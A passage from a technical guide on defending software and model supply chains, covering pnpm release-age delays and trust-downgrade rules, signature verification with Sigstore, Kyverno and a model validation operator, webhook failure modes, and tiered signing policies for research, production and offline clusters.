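The first, `minimumReleaseAge`, is a waiting period. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* says pnpm now ignores any version less than a day old by default, since the npm registry usually removes malicious versions within hours. Users of pnpm 10 had to set the delay themselves. *PNPM*, a release note from the software company CoreMedia, announces a one-day delay that exempts CoreMedia's own packages.

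A one-day delay protects only against attacks that people find quickly. bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth* (2026), a guide for Python users, suggests a seven-day delay for companies that can maintain their own copy of the package registry. It also describes the 2022 attack on the `ctx` package, which went undetected for about ten days, so a seven-day delay would have ended too soon. A backdoor in a model's weights could take far longer to find than a malicious script. If every company waited, there would also be no early victims to reveal an attack, so detection would depend on scanners and researchers.

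The second setting, `trustPolicy: no-downgrade`, compares the level of evidence behind a new release with that behind earlier ones. Kochan writes in *pnpm 10.21* that installation fails if a package that once came from a trusted publisher now has only provenance, or no evidence at all. This catches a thief who publishes from a laptop with a stolen token. It wouldn't catch a different identity with the same level of evidence, or a hijacked pipeline, as at TanStack, which would produce the usual level of evidence. The equivalent rule for models is to refuse unsigned releases from a publisher that normally signs. This needs no stored key, so a company could apply it to publishers it hasn't pinned yet.

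False alarms appeared almost immediately. One release later, Kochan's *pnpm 10.22* introduced a way to exempt packages and gave one version of the popular package `chokidar` as an example. Another installer, aube, has the same rule, and its manual, *Trust policy downgrades*, lists 12 packages that it exempts by default because legitimate releases had triggered the alarm. One of them is `ua-parser-js`, which an attacker hijacked in 2021, so the rule no longer protects aube's users against another weakly documented release of that package.

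The aube manual lists legitimate causes of downgrades, such as manual releases, separate release processes for older versions, and mirrors that drop the evidence when they copy a package. An internal model registry could cause the last of these by copying the weights without the signature file. The manual recommends exempting one exact version before exempting a whole package, which also works for model keys.

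People also need to know which rule stopped them and who can change it. In the forum thread *CircleCI build policy enforcement*, a user whose build failed with pnpm's release-age error tried editing the recorded time in a project file. The user suspected that the build service, CircleCI, was imposing the rule and charging customers for control over it. An import job's error message should therefore link to the approval ticket.

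### Where to enforce the rule

A company can check a model when importing it, when deploying a service that uses it, or when a program loads it into memory. Import is the best time to check the publisher's key against the pinned one, because the import job has the registry and namespace it is downloading from. Rejecting a model at import also leaves the old version running. Tools that run later often have much less information about the model's source.

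| Tool | What it checks | What the rule ties a key to | On a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS command in an import script | Model files | The registry and namespace that the script looks up | The script can stop the import |
| Sigstore policy-controller | Container images | A pattern of image addresses | Rejects the workload, or warns |
| Kyverno | Container images | A pattern of image addresses | Rejects the workload, or records the failure |
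| Model validation operator | Model files on a mounted disk | A folder on that disk | The workload doesn't start |

policy-controller and Kyverno both run on Kubernetes and check a request before the cluster starts a workload. A rule can say that images under `registry.example.com/example-lab/` need a signature from one particular key, which amounts to a row in a binding table. They can't check model files that a container downloads later, but they can protect a model if the company packages it as a container image and signs that image in a format they support.

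If one policy in Sigstore's policy-controller lists two keys, a signature from either is enough, so an administrator can add the new key beside the old one while both are in use. But if the administrator puts the new key in a separate policy for the same images, both policies must pass, so policy-controller rejects an image signed with only one of the keys. By default, it also rejects images that match no policy, but only in parts of the cluster that have opted in.

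Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* explains that teams can manage policies for their own part of a cluster without administrator rights. If such a policy were the only rule for an image, the team requesting a new model could approve its key itself. Kyverno also allows exceptions that bypass a policy, so the company should restrict who can create them.

The model validation operator, a Kubernetes add-on, does check model files. Its rule specifies a signer's identity and a folder such as `/data`, but has no field for the registry the files came from. When the operator launched, Sigstore supported only one such rule in each part of a cluster, which would be awkward for a company with 40 publishers. The operator better suits a company whose import job re-signs every approved model, because it then needs only the job's identity.

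It is also a young tool. Sigstore called it alpha software, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026) announced a preview version in March. Red Hat's *Technology previews* says the company doesn't recommend such features for production. In June, Ayushi and Sharma (2026), in *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, presented a setup that used the operator to verify models and Kyverno to block workloads that refer to unsigned ones. They listed quantised models, and models merged with adapters (small add-on files), among the cases that still cause trouble.

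### Why a check at load can stop a restart

Suppose a service runs a model on ten machines and checks the publisher's key every time the model loads. On Monday morning the security team suspends the key because of a reported theft. All ten machines keep working, since they have already loaded the model. That night one machine fails, and its replacement can't load the same files. Any machine that restarts for an update can't load them either, and the company can't add machines when traffic rises. The service loses capacity over several hours, and the engineer on call may not connect this with the key suspension that morning.

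An expired certificate or an unresponsive server holding the binding table could have the same effect. The check should "fail closed" (refuse the model when something is wrong), but it shouldn't depend on the publisher's current key. Instead, the program can compare the files with a local list of approved digests at load. This still catches tampering on disk, and a suspended key then blocks only new imports. If an approved version turns out to be malicious, the security team removes its digest and stops the running copies, ideally after choosing a replacement.

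The checking service can also fail. Tools such as Kyverno and the model validation operator use webhooks, which means that Kubernetes sends them a request about each new workload and, by default, rejects the workload if it gets no response. *The Wonders and Woes of Webhooks (in Kubernetes)*, a talk about such failures, describes a cluster where both copies of Kyverno happened to be running in the same part of the infrastructure when that part failed. Kubernetes tried to start new copies but blocked them, because they too needed approval from Kyverno.

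Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* advises administrators to exempt the webhook's own workloads, which would prevent this deadlock. It also says that webhooks that modify workloads should "fail open", so that requests continue if the webhook is down, and that a separate check should confirm the result. That check is essential for the model validation operator, which works by adding a verification step to each workload. If the operator is down and the cluster fails open, the workload starts without that step and loads the model unchecked. The company therefore needs another rule that rejects any model workload without the step.

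### A policy for research, production and offline systems

The right policy depends on what a malicious model could reach and how much a delay would cost.

| | Research | Production | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key with a valid cross-signature | Accept and log | Review, or accept for low-risk models | Review before transfer |
| New key without one | Warn, and run only in isolation | Block until approved | Block until approved |
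| Delay for new versions | None | Seven days, unless urgent | Seven days before transfer |
| Check at load | Digest, with a warning | Digest, and refuse a mismatch | Digest, and refuse a mismatch |
| If the checking service is down | Continue in isolation | Run approved versions and import nothing new | Use local files |

Researchers try many models once and discard them, so a two-day review would often not be worth the wait. A warning is enough for them if the machine has no customer data, no stored passwords and no route to production, and if the company bans pickle files. The job should record a key they accept this way as "seen" and keep it out of the production binding table. When a team wants to deploy one of these models, the production import job downloads it again and applies the stricter rule.

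In production, the company should check the publisher's key against the pin when it imports a model, and check the digest when it loads the model. It can let cross-signed keys through automatically for models whose compromise would cost less than its own break-even figure, and review the rest. An urgent fix can skip the seven-day delay, but it still needs an approved key. If the fix can't wait for key approval, a second person should approve a temporary exception for that version.

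Offline systems can't contact a publisher or learn that a key has been stolen. A connected import job should do both, re-sign the approved models with the company's key, and send them to the offline machines with the list of digests. Those machines then pin only the company's key. The University of Münster's *Image Validation* describes a similar arrangement for container images in clusters that can't reach Sigstore's servers. Kyverno verifies the images against a fixed local key and skips the public log.

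Somebody has to update these pins by hand. Sigstore warns that administrators who load a copy of its trust files into a disconnected cluster must rotate the keys and certificates themselves. The company should therefore include its next key in at least one transfer before using it. Offline machines also learn of withdrawn digests through these transfers, so if transfers are monthly, a machine could keep loading a model for up to a month after the rest of the company has stopped using it. An urgent withdrawal needs an extra transfer.
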